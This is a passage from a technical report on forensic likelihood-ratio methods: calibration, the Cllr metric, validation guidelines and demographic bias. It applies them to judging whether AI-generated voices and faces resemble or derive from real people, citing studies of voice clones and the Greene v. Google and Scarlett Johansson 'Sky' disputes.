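The software fits α and β to the pairs of known origin. As long as β is positive, a higher score gives a higher LR. If the scores follow two bell curves of equal width, the result is the same as the one those curves give. The curves in the look-alike example have equal widths, and its LRs follow ln(LR) = −14.875 + 35s, so a rise of 0.1 in the score multiplies the LR by about 33.

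The pool-adjacent-violators (PAV) algorithm assumes only that the LR should never fall as the score rises. Morrison (2015), in *Calculation of Forensic Likelihood Ratios*, illustrates it with seven scores, ranked from lowest to highest. Each different-person score starts with the value 0 and each same-person score with the value 1. Wherever a value is higher than the next one, the algorithm replaces both with their average, and it keeps enlarging these pools until the values never fall:

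| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After one step | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Final values | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |

The final values are treated as probabilities that a pair shows the same person. A probability of 0.67 means odds of 2 to 1. Four of the seven scores came from same-person pairs and three from different-person pairs, so the prior odds were 4 to 3, and the LR for a value of 0.67 is 2 / (4/3) = 1.5. The two lowest scores get an LR of 0, and the two highest get an infinite one. PAV also makes the LR jump at some scores and stay flat between them. Morrison advises caution with PAV and says a smoother method may be preferable.

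### Where the data run out

In the worked example, a score of 0.60, which is ordinary for a same-person pair, gives an LR of 15 billion when the alternative is a stranger. That LR is larger than the number of people alive, and it comes from the far tail of the different-person curve, where nobody has observed a score.

A simple rule shows how much data a large LR needs. Take all the results that have an LR of at least k. Together they are at least k times as probable under H₁ as under H₂. Their probability under H₁ can't be more than 1, so under H₂ it can't be more than 1/k:

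P(LR ≥ k | H₂) ≤ 1/k

An LR of 1,000 or more should therefore occur in at most one of every 1,000 different-source comparisons, which an examiner can't check with only 50 comparisons. As a rule of thumb, Vergeer asks for 1,000 different-source scores to support LRs up to 1,000, and 100 same-source scores to support LRs down to 1/100. By that rule, an LR of 15 billion would need about 15 billion different-source comparisons.

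Examiners can also cap the LR. The method of empirical lower and upper bounds (ELUB), which Vergeer and four colleagues published in 2016, uses pairs of known origin to find where LRs stop being more useful than having no LR at all, and replaces anything more extreme with the nearest bound. The Netherlands Forensic Institute's LR software implements ELUB in its *lir.algorithms.bayeserror module* and offers a newer way of setting the limits in its *lir.algorithms.invariance_bounds module*. *Avoiding overstating the strength of forensic evidence* tests ELUB alongside a Bayesian method and a modified logistic regression, both of which also pull LRs toward 1.

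If an auditor's data cap the LR at 1,000 and the prior odds are 1 to 10,000, even a perfect similarity score can raise the odds only to 1 to 10.

### What a similarity score leaves out

All these methods start from a score. In a score-based method, the score becomes the evidence, and the examiner no longer uses the measurements behind it. A feature-based method models the measurements themselves:

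LR = P(measurements of the trace | measurements of the suspect, H₁) / P(measurements of the trace | H₂)

The top of this fraction measures similarity and the bottom measures typicality. An ordinary distance or similarity score measures only similarity. Although the different-person scores come from the relevant population, they show how often two people are this similar, not how common this particular face or voice is.

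Morrison and Enzinger (2018), in *Score based procedures for the calculation of forensic likelihood ratios*, measured how much this matters. Nobody knows the true distributions in real cases, so they simulated a population with distributions they specified, which let them calculate the true LRs. Each object in the simulation has a single measurement. The average for each source varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 2, and repeated measurements of one source vary around its average with a standard deviation of 1.

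If a known source has an average of 2, traces measuring 1 and 3 are equally far from it. But a measurement of 3 is rarer in this population, so its true likelihood ratio is 3.3, compared with 1.5 for a measurement of 1. With unlimited data, a method that uses only the distance would give about 1.9 for both.

Morrison's longer report on an earlier version of the simulation gives the size of the errors. The table shows the typical difference between the estimated and true LRs on a logarithmic scale, and the approximate factor this corresponds to. The combined scores account for both similarity and typicality.

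| What the method used | How it obtained the LR | Error in log₁₀ LR | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurements | Directly | 0.050 | 1.1 |
| Combined score | PAV | 0.072 | 1.2 |
| Combined score | Smoothed histograms | 0.088 | 1.2 |
| Combined score | Logistic regression | 0.124 | 1.3 |
| Distance only | Bell curves | 0.192 | 1.6 |
| Similarity only | Smoothed histograms | 0.204 | 1.6 |
| Combined score | Bell curves of equal width | 0.281 | 1.9 |
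| Combined score | Bell curves of different widths | 0.552 | 3.6 |

A factor of 1.6 is large here because the true LRs only range from about 0.3 to 3.7. But the last two rows show that a poor conversion can cause more error than a poor score. The combined scores didn't follow bell curves, and fitting bell curves to them anyway gave the worst results in the table.

Morrison and Enzinger also tested a match or non-match procedure like the one that President Obama's science advisers recommended in 2016. Its error rates imply an LR for every match:

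LR = (1 − FNMR) / FMR

When the likelihood ratio (LR) depends only on whether the score passes the threshold, a false non-match rate (FNMR) of 3% and a false match rate (FMR) of 0.1% give an LR of 970 for every score above it, whether barely above or close to 1. In the simulation, the LRs from this method were much further from the true values than those from any of the other scoring methods tested, whatever the threshold.

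They then compared real recordings of 61 speakers, pairing a noisy telephone call with a police interview. They measured performance with the log-likelihood-ratio cost (Cllr), which is 0 for a perfect method and 1 for a method that always reports an LR of 1. Similarity-only scores had a Cllr of 1.018, so on average they were slightly worse than always reporting an LR of 1. Scores that included typicality had a Cllr of 0.415.

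That result probably doesn't apply directly to cosine similarity between modern embeddings. The similarity score in the test came from an older kind of speaker model and barely separated same-speaker from different-speaker pairs, whereas ArcFace separates same-person from different-person pairs of faces very well. Training on thousands of people might also lead an embedding to encode some information about rarity. But Vergeer points out that nobody knows whether or how neural networks account for rarity. An auditor who calibrates cosine scores should therefore assume that the LR may be too high for someone with a common type of face.

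### Are there alternatives to scores?

Neumann and Ausdemore (2019), in *Defence Against the Modern Arts*, trace score-based LRs to the late 1990s and early 2000s, when researchers on voices, fingerprints and other complex evidence wanted to avoid probability models that they couldn't compute. The number of values to estimate in such a model grows quickly with the number of measurements. A bell-shaped model of 18 measurements has 171 variances and covariances, while one for an ArcFace embedding of 512 numbers has 131,328. The examiner needs one set of these values for the differences between people and another for the differences between photographs of one person.

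Neumann and Ausdemore nevertheless reject score-based LRs, because these can overstate or understate the evidence unpredictably. A score-based LR is in effect an average over all the pairs that would get the same score, so it tends to be too high for people with common features and too low for people with rare ones. *Score-based likelihood ratios to evaluate forensic pattern evidence* (2020) shows that a score still places probable limits on the LR that the full data would give. Examiners would need the lower limit to make sure they weren't overstating the evidence, but it depends on information they don't have in practice.

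Vergeer defends scores with two arguments. First, there is no single true LR, because an LR's value always depends on the data, the model and what counts as evidence. Second, a score-based LR should be compared with having no LR at all. Vergeer proves that well-calibrated LRs from almost every type of method, including similarity-only scores, improve on the prior odds when averaged over many cases. Feature-based methods do better in theory, but the best kind needs so many measurements of each new suspect that Vergeer calls it virtually impossible for most evidence. The simplest score-based kind needs about 220 measurements in total, and examiners can reuse them from case to case.

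Morrison and Enzinger had anticipated part of this defense. They argue that an examiner who chooses a score has already made the full measurement and is discarding part of it, unlike someone who chooses to measure an object's width instead of its length.

The right choice depends on the purpose. An auditor deciding which of 100,000 generated faces to inspect cares about average performance, so a calibrated score is good enough. In a dispute about one person, good average performance doesn't help if the LR is too high because that person has a common type of face. Vergeer accepts that this bias is unwanted, but argues that feature-based methods have biases too, which may be harder to notice and correct.

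A newer method may narrow the gap. *Feature-Based Likelihood Ratios for Forensic Science* (Vergeer, September 2026) takes the standard feature-based model, which uses bell curves for the variation between sources and within each source, and trains it like a neural network. Researchers usually choose the model's parameters to fit the data as closely as possible. Vergeer instead adjusted them to reduce the Cllr directly, which favors accurate LRs even where the data don't follow bell curves.

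The test used 18 chemical measurements of each of 1,053 pieces of glass from Dutch casework. The best version had an average Cllr of 0.034. The best earlier feature-based method had a Cllr of 0.15 when other researchers tested it on similar German data. The institute's existing system, which calibrates the model's output as if it were a score, did better than both, at 0.022.

The new method has not been tested on faces or voices. Vergeer cites another recent attempt to improve feature-based LRs, which used speaker embeddings and lowered the Cllr only from 0.189 to 0.163. Even on glass, a typical run of the new method did worse than always reporting an LR of 1 when the prior odds were 1 to 1,000 or lower, because its largest LRs were unreliable. An auditor searching for one person among many thousands would start from odds at least that low.

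## Which explanations should be compared when the output is not a recording of anyone?

Forensic examiners usually compare two explanations, that the samples have the same source or that they have different sources. One of these must be true for a glass fragment, which came from either the window in question or another one, and for a recorded phone call, because somebody was speaking. Both are false for a generated voice, because neither the suspect nor anyone else said the words. An examiner can still calculate a likelihood ratio (LR), but it only shows which of the two false explanations fits the sound better.

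### What an examiner makes of a clone

In *Same Speaker, Not Human*, Malinka, Firc and colleagues (2026) tried this with two forensic voice examiners. Only three people in the Czech Republic routinely did this work. For each of four Czech public figures, the researchers prepared one genuine recording of four sentences, two complete clones, and two genuine recordings with one sentence replaced by a clone. Half the clones came from YourTTS, an open-source system from 2022, and half from a 2024 version of the commercial service ElevenLabs. Both systems used about three minutes of the person's speech.

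One examiner analyzed all 20 recordings with the usual tools. The software compared speaker embeddings from each recording with those from another genuine recording of the same person, and calculated a likelihood ratio for the same speaker versus different speakers. The examiner also listened to the recordings, measured pitch and wrote a conclusion, knowing that some recordings might be synthetic.

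| Recordings | LRs | Conclusions that raised possible synthesis |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 3.1 to 388 | 0 of 4 |
| YourTTS, all four sentences | 0.00000009 to 0.97 | 4 of 4 |
| ElevenLabs, all four sentences | 0.002, 4.6, 14.9 and 32.7 | 2 of 4 |
| ElevenLabs, one sentence | 6.6 to 85.7 | 1 of 4 |

The examiner didn't suspect the two complete ElevenLabs clones with the highest LRs, 14.9 and 32.7. The second had an average pitch of 114 Hz, compared with 88 Hz in the person's real recording. Replacing a single sentence was even harder to detect, probably because the software calculates one LR for the whole recording, and three of the four sentences were genuine.

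Listening alone did not reliably distinguish genuine speech from cloned speech. In a separate test, this examiner correctly accepted all 16 genuine Czech sentences but identified only 4 of the 16 sentences from the complete ElevenLabs clones as synthetic. The other examiner identified all 16 cloned sentences but also called 11 of the 16 genuine ones synthetic.

This is a serious failure for a court deciding whether a suspect made a phone call, because an LR of 32.7 could help convict someone who didn't make it. Malinka and colleagues recommend reporting the speaker LR separately from any conclusion about whether the recording is synthetic. They say that if the laboratory can't validate its deepfake detector on similar recordings, it should report that it can't determine whether the recording is synthetic.

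For an auditor looking for leaked voices, the same high LRs are a success, because the clones were made from real people's recordings and a leakage test should detect those that also sound like those people. If any LR above 1 counts as a detection, the software detected three of the four complete ElevenLabs clones and none of the complete YourTTS clones. The YourTTS clones may have been poor likenesses.

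The study covers only four speakers and one examiner's casework, so it can show that modern clones sometimes pass as the real speaker, but not how often. It also lacks clones of other people with similar voices, the comparison an auditor needs most. For example, a clone of the speaker's brother might also have received an LR of 32.7.

### Three pairs of propositions

An auditor therefore needs pairs of propositions that could be true of a generated output. The auditor needs one pair for resemblance and two for derivation, because a person's data can enter the system during training or when somebody uses it.

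| Question | Explanations to compare | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | People who know X would take the output for X, or they wouldn't | Judgments of good and bad likenesses by people who know the person |
| Training | The training data included X, or it didn't | Outputs from comparable models trained with and without X |
| Reference | The user supplied a photograph or recording of X, or didn't | Outputs made from references of X, from references of similar people, and without a reference |

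The answers can differ for the same output, so an LR for one pair can't stand in for an LR for another.

### Would people who know X take it for X?

Of the three, this is the closest to the question at issue in publicity law. The evidence can be people's judgments or a similarity score that an auditor has calibrated against them.

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned the voices of 220 people with ElevenLabs and asked 304 listeners whether two clips came from the same person. The median listener said yes for 83.3% of pairs of a real voice and its clone, and for 11.1% of pairs of two real people with similar voices. A listener is therefore about 7.5 times as likely to say yes for a clone of the speaker as for a similar-sounding person (83.3 / 11.1), though this is a rough figure because medians aren't quite probabilities.

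The ratio also depends heavily on the experiment. Tang and Groh's listeners judged the two voices to be the same person in 59% of pairs with a clone and 26% of pairs of different speakers, a ratio of only 2.3.

Neither ratio shows what the speaker's friends would hear, because Barrington and colleagues used listeners who didn't know the speakers, and Tang and Groh used members of the public listening to public figures. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (2025) points out that a clone good enough to fool strangers may not convince people who know the voice well. *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices* (2025) has a more suitable design. The researchers cloned the voices of pairs of people who knew each other, then collected ratings from 47 of those people and 47 strangers.

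Familiarity may help less with faces. Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, gave ChatGPT photographs of 100 celebrities and asked for a new picture of each person in a different pose. Viewers saw a picture with the celebrity's name and had to say whether it was a real photograph or a generated one. They judged about 70% of the real photographs and about 68% of the generated pictures to be real, so their answers barely distinguished the two. People who knew a face very well were better at accepting real photographs of it, but no better at spotting generated ones.

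Placing two real photographs beside the picture raised the detection rate for generated pictures from 32% to 56%. An auditor should probably leave such photographs out to measure what people would believe on social media, and include them to measure how exact a likeness is. The test also asked about realism and likeness together, and viewers knew whom to expect because they were shown the name. A recognition test for leakage would have to show the picture without a name and see whether viewers name anyone unprompted.

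### Did the model learn from X's data?

To answer this with an LR, an auditor needs to know how closely outputs resemble X when the model has learned from X and when it hasn't. The auditor therefore needs comparable models of both kinds, like those trained with and without a given record in LiRA. For a large commercial generator, only the developer could realistically make them.

In *Greene v. Google* (2026), a similarity score alone has to distinguish between the possible explanations for a generated voice. David Greene, a former host of the US radio program *Morning Edition*, sued Google over the male voice in NotebookLM, a tool that turns documents into podcast-style conversations. A forensic software company compared that voice with Greene's and reported a confidence rating of 53% to 60%, on a scale from −100% to 100%, that Google had used Greene's voice in training. But the company treats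 anything above 50% as "relatively high" evidence that two samples come from the same speaker, which is a different claim from Google having trained on Greene's voice. Neither claim is the same as saying that the NotebookLM voice sounds like Greene.

The scale looks like cosine similarity multiplied by 100. If so, the rating isn't obviously high, because Barrington and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.6 when they paired each speaker with the most similar other speaker. They may have used a different recognizer, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable. For the same reason, the rating means little without scores from similar-sounding men.

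The company tested other hosts from NPR, the network that makes *Morning Edition*, and found little or no similarity to the NotebookLM voice. This weakens the explanation that Google had produced a generic public-radio voice. It doesn't address the possibility that the voice came from a hired actor who happens to sound like Greene. The complaint argues that Greene's voice couldn't appear in the output unless it had been in the training data, but such an actor's voice could produce the same resemblance.

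The complaint also makes an argument that doesn't depend on training. It alleges that, whatever the technical means, Google made the voice so similar to Greene's that ordinary listeners reasonably took it for his. According to TheWrap, friends wrote to ask Greene whether he had licensed his voice, which is some evidence for this claim. But such messages are a biased sample, because friends who notice no resemblance have no reason to write.

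According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the lawsuit alleges that Google trained on Greene's voice but offers no proof. In October 2026, a California judge overruled Google's demurrer (Coats, 2026, *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court*). A demurrer is an argument that a claim would fail even if the alleged facts were true, so the judge didn't have to decide what Google had trained on.

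### Did a user supply X's photograph or recording?

This is the easiest of the three to test, because anyone with access to the tool can make the comparison data. An auditor can generate speech from several clips of X and from clips of people who sound like X, then see which group the disputed output fits better. In Tsuda's case, the second group would include speech cloned from men with similarly deep voices, to stand in for the uploader's friend. If the provider kept the uploaded files, those would be much better evidence than any score.

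Supplying a reference doesn't always produce a likeness. In another experiment, Kramer and colleagues gave ChatGPT photographs of ordinary people and asked for a fictional person with the same general characteristics, lighting and background. Each generated picture drew on a real person's photograph but wasn't meant to show that person.

It can also be hard to tell whether a likeness came from the training data or from a reference photograph. ChatGPT refused to generate celebrities by name, so Kramer and colleagues uploaded photographs without names. It still sometimes refused, for example with Tom Hanks, which suggests that it recognized some of the faces. The likenesses it did produce could therefore have come from the upload, from what the model had already learned, or from both. An auditor could upload equally good photographs of people who were certainly not in the training data. If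 their likenesses were just as good, the upload alone would be enough to explain the celebrity likenesses.

### Which population is relevant?

The likelihood ratio (LR) also depends on where a coincidental resemblance could have come from. For a generated output, the possible sources include all people, people who fit the prompt, and the generator's other outputs.

Take the nurse whose portrait came from a hospital website. Suppose an output for "a friendly nurse" has a similarity score of 0.45 with her portrait, and a model that had learned her face would reach at least 0.45 half the time. The other numbers here are invented too:

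| Compared with her portrait | Share scoring at least 0.45 | LR for a score of at least 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of random people | 1 in 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Photographs of women of her age in nurse's uniform | 1 in 500 | 250 |
| Outputs for the same prompt from models trained without her | 1 in 50 | 25 |

The population of all people is too broad, because the prompt already explains why the output shows a nurse. People who fit the prompt are a better population for estimating how many real women the picture could be mistaken for. But comparing the picture with them doesn't show how often a generator would produce this likeness by chance, because generators may favor certain kinds of face, and their pictures may share a style that raises or lowers every score. For the training question, the right comparison is therefore with other outputs.

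An auditor who has only the disputed generator can use its other outputs for comparison, with some care. If the model has learned the nurse's face, other pictures generated from the prompt "a friendly nurse" may show her too. Those pictures would make a high score look ordinary and hide the leak.

Police send a forensic voice examiner a suspect's recording because it already sounds like the offender's. Morrison, Ochoa and Thiruvaran (2012), in *Database selection for forensic voice comparison*, therefore conclude that the alternative speaker should usually come from people who sound similar enough to the offender that police would have submitted their recordings too. They suggest having a panel of listeners choose those people. An automatic version of the procedure outperformed random selection, although it didn't follow their reasoning exactly.

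*Exploring speaker similarity based selection of relevant populations* (Gerlach, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) also found that choosing similar-sounding speakers improved the overall Cllr, a measure that penalizes misleading likelihood ratios, though the effect on individual cases varied. Selecting speakers at random or by demographic information gave nearly the same Cllr once the group approached 50 speakers.

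The same reasoning applies to an auditor who examines an output because a search ranked it first or somebody complained. The fair comparison is with other outputs that would have been noticed in the same way, which will be unusually good look-alikes.

Experts disagree about how narrow the relevant population should be. Hughes and Foulkes (2017), in *What is the relevant population?*, examine how the LR changes when the population is limited to one regional background. Hughes and Rhodes (2018) describe a dispute over whether the expert should make that choice. One view is that an expert shouldn't build the speaker's accent, age or sex into the alternative explanation unless the parties agree on it or the court can judge it without an expert's help. Morrison and others reply that a vague alternative makes the comparison unreliable, and that a group of the wrong age, sex or language inflates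 the LR. For generated outputs, a saved prompt would settle part of this, because nobody has to infer the traits from the sound if the user asked for "an older man with a Scottish accent".

### The "Sky" voice

In the dispute over whether ChatGPT's "Sky" voice imitated Scarlett Johansson, the US broadcaster NPR asked an Arizona State University lab to compare Sky with the voices of about 600 professional actresses. The lab used several AI models and found that Johansson's voice was closer to Sky than 98% of the others, according to NPR's *Voice analysis shows striking similarity between Scarlett Johansson and ChatGPT* (2024).

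About a dozen of the 600 actresses, or 2%, had voices at least as close as Johansson's. The models often rated Anne Hathaway and Keri Russell as closer than Johansson. Any voice, even one that resembles nobody famous, has a closest 2% among 600 actresses. The result is informative only because listeners had picked out Johansson before the lab ran its test.

The percentile also isn't a likelihood ratio (LR). It describes how often an actress from this group would be as close to Sky as Johansson is, which gives at most the denominator. The numerator depends on how close Johansson would be if OpenAI had cloned her voice. A good clone might be expected to rank her first almost every time.

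The same percentile can support either side, depending on the alternative explanation. Suppose Johansson ranked 13th and the evidence is any rank from 2nd to 13th. A randomly chosen actress would land in that range 2% of the time. If a clone of Johansson would put her there 10% of the time, and first in most other cases, the likelihood ratio (LR) is 0.10 / 0.02 = 5 in favor of cloning. If the alternative is instead another actress whose voice already reminds people of Johansson, and such a voice would put Johansson in that range 40% of the time, the LR is 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25, which favors the other actress. (The 10% and 40% are invented.)

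The lab's result is most useful for the recognition question because it shows that listeners weren't imagining the resemblance. It can't measure how many people would mistake Sky for Johansson, and it has little bearing on what OpenAI used in training. Sky's voice was slightly higher in pitch, less breathy and more expressive than Johansson's, but the estimated vocal tract length was identical. That match is weak evidence if many women share the same length. Visar Berisha, who led the analysis, concluded that the voices were "similar but likely not identical".

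OpenAI says that Sky is the natural voice of an actress other than Johansson. According to OpenAI's *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024), the casting call went out on May 10, 2023 and drew more than 400 submissions in under a week. The actors recorded in June and July. On September 11, two weeks before the voices launched, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, first approached Johansson about becoming a sixth voice.

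The Washington Post's *OpenAI didn’t copy Scarlett Johansson’s voice for ChatGPT, records show* (2024) supports much of this account. Documents and interviews indicated that OpenAI had hired the actress who voiced Sky months before it approached Johansson. The actress's natural voice sounded identical to Sky in brief recordings of her audition, and she said that people who knew her well had never compared her to Johansson.

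Two companies that sell voice technology also doubted that OpenAI had cloned Johansson. In IT Brew's *Synthetic media expert finds no voice match between Scarlett Johansson’s real voice* (2024), Rijul Gupta, head of the deepfake detection company DeepMedia, found no match between the voices and called cloning "very unlikely". He added that only OpenAI knew whether it had used her voice. Ahmed (2024), in *Analysis of the Scarlett Johansson and Open AI Sky AI Voice Controversy*, used a speaker recognition tool from the voice-cloning company Resemble AI, found the voices similar but distinguishable, and concluded that Sky was "not a direct clone".

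DeepMedia's result may not conflict with the university's, because Johansson's voice could be closer to the output than those of 98% of actresses and still fall below a threshold for a match. But the lack of a match is weak evidence against cloning unless the analyst knows how clones usually score. In the study by Malinka and colleagues, one complete ElevenLabs clone received a likelihood ratio of 0.002, which strongly favors a different speaker, even though the clone was made from the voice of the person it was compared with.

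A better test of OpenAI's account would compare Sky with recordings of both Johansson and the hired actress. If Sky were far closer to the actress, that would support the account, although Johansson's voice could still have been among the data used to train an underlying speech model. That result also wouldn't defeat a publicity claim like Bette Midler's, which involved a hired imitator. Such a claim would depend on whether OpenAI chose the actress for her resemblance to Johansson. The casting dates are evidence against this, while Altman's actions are evidence for it. He approached Johansson a second time days before a new version of ChatGPT launched in May 2024, and on launch day he posted one word, "her", the title of a film in which she voices an AI.

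## How can a likelihood-ratio method be checked?

Researchers can check a likelihood-ratio (LR) method by running it on many pairs of known origin. They see whether same-person pairs get high LRs and different-person pairs get low ones, and whether the LRs are the right size. Nobody can check a single LR against the truth. If an examiner reports an LR of 40 and the two photographs turn out to show different people, the examiner may have done nothing wrong, because an LR of 40 allows for that.

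### The log-likelihood-ratio cost

The usual measure is the log-likelihood-ratio cost (Cllr), which gives every LR a penalty and averages the penalties:

Cllr = ½ · [ (1/N_s) · Σᵢ log₂(1 + 1/LRᵢ) + (1/N_d) · Σⱼ log₂(1 + LRⱼ) ]

- The first sum covers the N_s same-person pairs, where a low LR is costly.
- The second covers the N_d different-person pairs, where a high LR is costly.

Here are four invented comparisons:

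| Pair | LR | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Same person | 100 | log₂(1.01) = 0.014 |
| Same person | 3 | log₂(1.33) = 0.415 |
| Different people | 0.02 | log₂(1.02) = 0.029 |
| Different people | 7 | log₂(8) = 3 |

The same-person penalties average 0.215 and the different-person penalties average 1.514. Cllr is their mean, 0.86. A method that always reports an LR of 1 receives a penalty of log₂(2) = 1 for every pair, so this method is only slightly better than an uninformative one. Most of the Cllr comes from the misleading LR of 7. The Cllr would be 0.26 if that pair had received an LR of 0.5, and 2.6 if it had received 1,000.

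A method can do badly because it ranks the pairs in the wrong order, or because it ranks them well but gives LRs of the wrong size. Cllr-min measures only the first problem. Researchers calculate it by applying the pool-adjacent-violators (PAV) algorithm to the test results themselves, which gives the best LRs the ranking allows, and then recalculating Cllr. The four pairs above, ordered from lowest to highest LR, are different, same, different, same. PAV pools the middle two, and the LRs become 0, 1, 1 and infinity. The middle pairs now have a penalty of 1 each and the outer pairs have none, so Cllr-min is 0.5.

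The remaining 0.36 is calibration error, or Cllr-cal. Better calibration can reduce this part, while improving a poor ranking requires a better recognizer. According to Vergeer, calibration error made up 70% of the Cllr of 0.15 in the best earlier feature-based method for glass.

A good Cllr is harder to define. *An overview of log likelihood ratio cost in forensic science* (van Lierop, Ramos and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 136 publications on automated LR methods, 80 of which reported Cllr. The values for speaker recognition ranged from 0.009 to 0.98. In one face comparison study, the best result was 0.12 on images from a 2011 proficiency test and 1.66 on images from the 2020 test. Because the values depend so much on the test data, van Lierop and colleagues couldn't establish a normal range, and they recommend that researchers use shared public datasets.

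### Tippett plots and misleading evidence

A Tippett plot shows every LR in a test, instead of one average, along a logarithmic horizontal axis. One curve gives the share of same-person pairs with an LR at or below each value, and the other gives the share of different-person pairs with an LR at or above it. If both curves lie too far to the right, the method gives LRs that are too high for both kinds of pair, a fault that wouldn't be evident from Cllr alone.

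The heights of the curves at an LR of 1 show the rates of misleading evidence. In the example, no same-person pair has an LR below 1, but one of the two different-person pairs has an LR above 1, so the rates are 0% and 50%. A misleading LR of 2 counts the same in these rates as one of 2 million. The book chapter *Performance of likelihood ratio methods* warns that very poor material can produce large LRs for the wrong proposition, which statisticians call strong misleading evidence.

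A court can also use the plot for a simple check on an LR reported in a case. For example, the LRs in a test might range from 1/1,000 to 100, while the examiner reports an LR of 10,000 in the case. Morrison, Enzinger and colleagues (2021), in *Consensus on validation of forensic voice comparison*, call such a result suspicious because the test data probably don't represent the case.

### What the guidelines require

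Didier Meuwly, Daniel Ramos and Rudolf Haraksim published a general guideline for validating LR methods in 2017. Under the guideline, a laboratory checks six properties of the method. For each property, it chooses a measure and a pass mark, describes the data and the experiment, and records a pass or a fail. Their companion paper, Ramos, Haraksim and Meuwly (2016), *Likelihood ratio data to report the validation of a forensic fingerprint evaluation*, works through an example in which they compared a method that turns the scores of a police fingerprint system into LRs with a simpler method.

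| Property | What it means | Pass mark in the example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | LRs agree with the truth overall | Cllr no higher than the simpler method's 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Discriminating power | LRs separate the two kinds of pair | Cllr-min no higher than 0.145 | 0.14 |
| Calibration | LRs are the right size | Calibration error rises by at most 0.1 on real cases | From 0.01 to 0.06 |
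| Robustness | LRs stay moderate when data are scarce | Less extreme than the simpler method | Worst misleading LR about 10⁹, against more than 10⁹⁰ |
| Coherence | More detail gives better results | Cllr falls with each added ridge feature | Mostly |
| Generalization | Performance holds up on new data | Cllr rises by at most 0.1 on real cases | From 0.146 to 0.165 |

Ramos and colleagues passed the method on all six criteria, but some of the passes were generous. A well-calibrated method should produce a misleading LR of a billion at most once in a billion comparisons, and this test had about 8.3 million comparisons. The method passed because the simpler method was far worse. On coherence, the Cllr rose from 0.074 with ten ridge features to 0.1 with eleven, apparently because the police system switches to another algorithm at ten. The researchers recorded this as a pass "with remark". A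 court told that a method is validated therefore needs to ask what the pass marks were and who chose them.

The guideline recommends using separate data to develop and validate a method. Ramos and colleagues developed theirs on simulated fingermarks and validated it on 58 marks from real cases. But nobody knows for certain who left a mark at a crime scene, so they had to rely on examiners' earlier decisions.

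The main requirement in the voice consensus by Morrison, Meuwly and 11 colleagues is that the test data match the case. In each test pair, one recording should resemble the disputed one in noise, transmission, length and speaking style, and the other should resemble the known recording of the suspect. The speakers should come from the relevant population, and the system should not have been trained on any recordings of them. Examiners have to judge whether the match is close enough, and they should tell the court that this judgment is subjective. If they can't obtain suitable data, they should not compare the recordings in the case.

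The consensus rejects strict pass marks for Cllr. Ramos and colleagues mention 0.2 as an example of a pass mark a laboratory might choose, while Morrison and colleagues accept any well-calibrated system with a Cllr below 1. A weak system mostly gives likelihood ratios near 1, but several weak pieces of independent evidence can add up to a strong case. An examiner who finds poor calibration, however, should stop.

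These rules would be hard to meet for a generated voice. One item in every test pair would have to come from the same generator as the disputed output and be made in the same way. If the question is whether a large commercial generator was trained on a person's recordings, only the developer could realistically make the comparison data, so under the consensus an independent examiner would usually have to decline to give an LR.

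Meuwly later helped to develop an international standard for forensic analysis and interpretation, according to the University of Twente's *Interview with Didier Meuwly*.

### One calibration for everyone

Matching data are especially scarce for blurred security-camera images of people from groups that appear in few research collections. Geradts used image generators to make such data for *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (2026), a study the Netherlands Forensic Institute published in November. Geradts created 4,991 synthetic people across 18 ancestry groups, both genders and five age bands. Each person got a passport photograph and appeared in 13 everyday scenes, which Geradts also degraded to look like security-camera stills and video. This produced 689,484 pairs, and every different-person pair showed two people of the same ancestry and gender.

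Geradts tested seven open-source face recognizers and a commercial one used in forensic work. Geradts converted their scores to likelihood ratios using logistic regression with limits on extreme values, first with one calibration for everyone and then with a separate one for each ancestry group. The difference between the two results shows how far the single calibration overstates or understates the evidence for a group.

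On passport photographs, false match rates hardly differed between groups. On security-camera stills and video, the recognizers falsely matched South Asian, Southeast Asian and Afro-Caribbean strangers two to three times as often as average, and almost never falsely matched European strangers. A high score is weaker evidence that two images show the same person if strangers in that group often get high scores, but a single calibration for all groups does not account for this. Averaged over seven recognizers, it overstated the LR by a factor of 2.1 for Indonesian faces and understated it by a factor of 2.6 for Northern European faces, relative to the average group. For example, if the calibration is correct for the average group and gives an LR of 100 to one pair of images from each of these two groups, the LRs should be about 47 for the Indonesian pair and 257 for the Northern European pair.

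This error doesn't show up in the overall Cllr, and calibrating each group separately didn't improve it. More accurate recognizers weren't fairer either. The newest one had the best Cllr on stills but the largest differences between groups on video. Image quality explained little of the differences between groups. When Geradts added quality to one recognizer's calibration, its Cllr on video fell from 0.44 to 0.26, but those differences stayed the same.

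The generators could have caused part of the effect by making some groups look too uniform. With one generator, Geradts discarded 70% of the West African candidates as near-duplicates, compared with 26% of the Northern European ones. On a second generator's images, the differences in LRs were about half as large. Geradts therefore repeated the test on two collections of real faces with known identities, BFW (800 people) and RFW (4,000 people). The next table gives averages over six open-source recognizers. An LR factor of 2.4 means the single calibration gave LRs 2.4 times too high, relative to the average group.

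| Group | False match rate relative to average, BFW | LR factor, BFW | False match rate relative to average, RFW | LR factor, RFW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian | 1.70 | 2.4 | 1.14 | 1.3 |
| Asian | 1.41 | 1.4 | 1.07 | 0.8 |
| Black | 0.72 | 1.0 | 1.63 | 1.3 |
| White | 0.17 | 0.3 | 0.13 | 0.8 |

Results from both collections confirm that using one calibration for every group overstates the evidence for Indian faces and understates it for White faces. Geradts says it also overstates LRs for Black faces, but their average shift in BFW was zero. The effect was much smaller in RFW, where the images are good enough to separate same-person from different-person pairs clearly in every group. FairFace, a third collection of real faces, has no identity labels, so it could be used to measure only false matches. With the commercial system, the group with the most false matches had 8.7 times as many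 as the group with the fewest.

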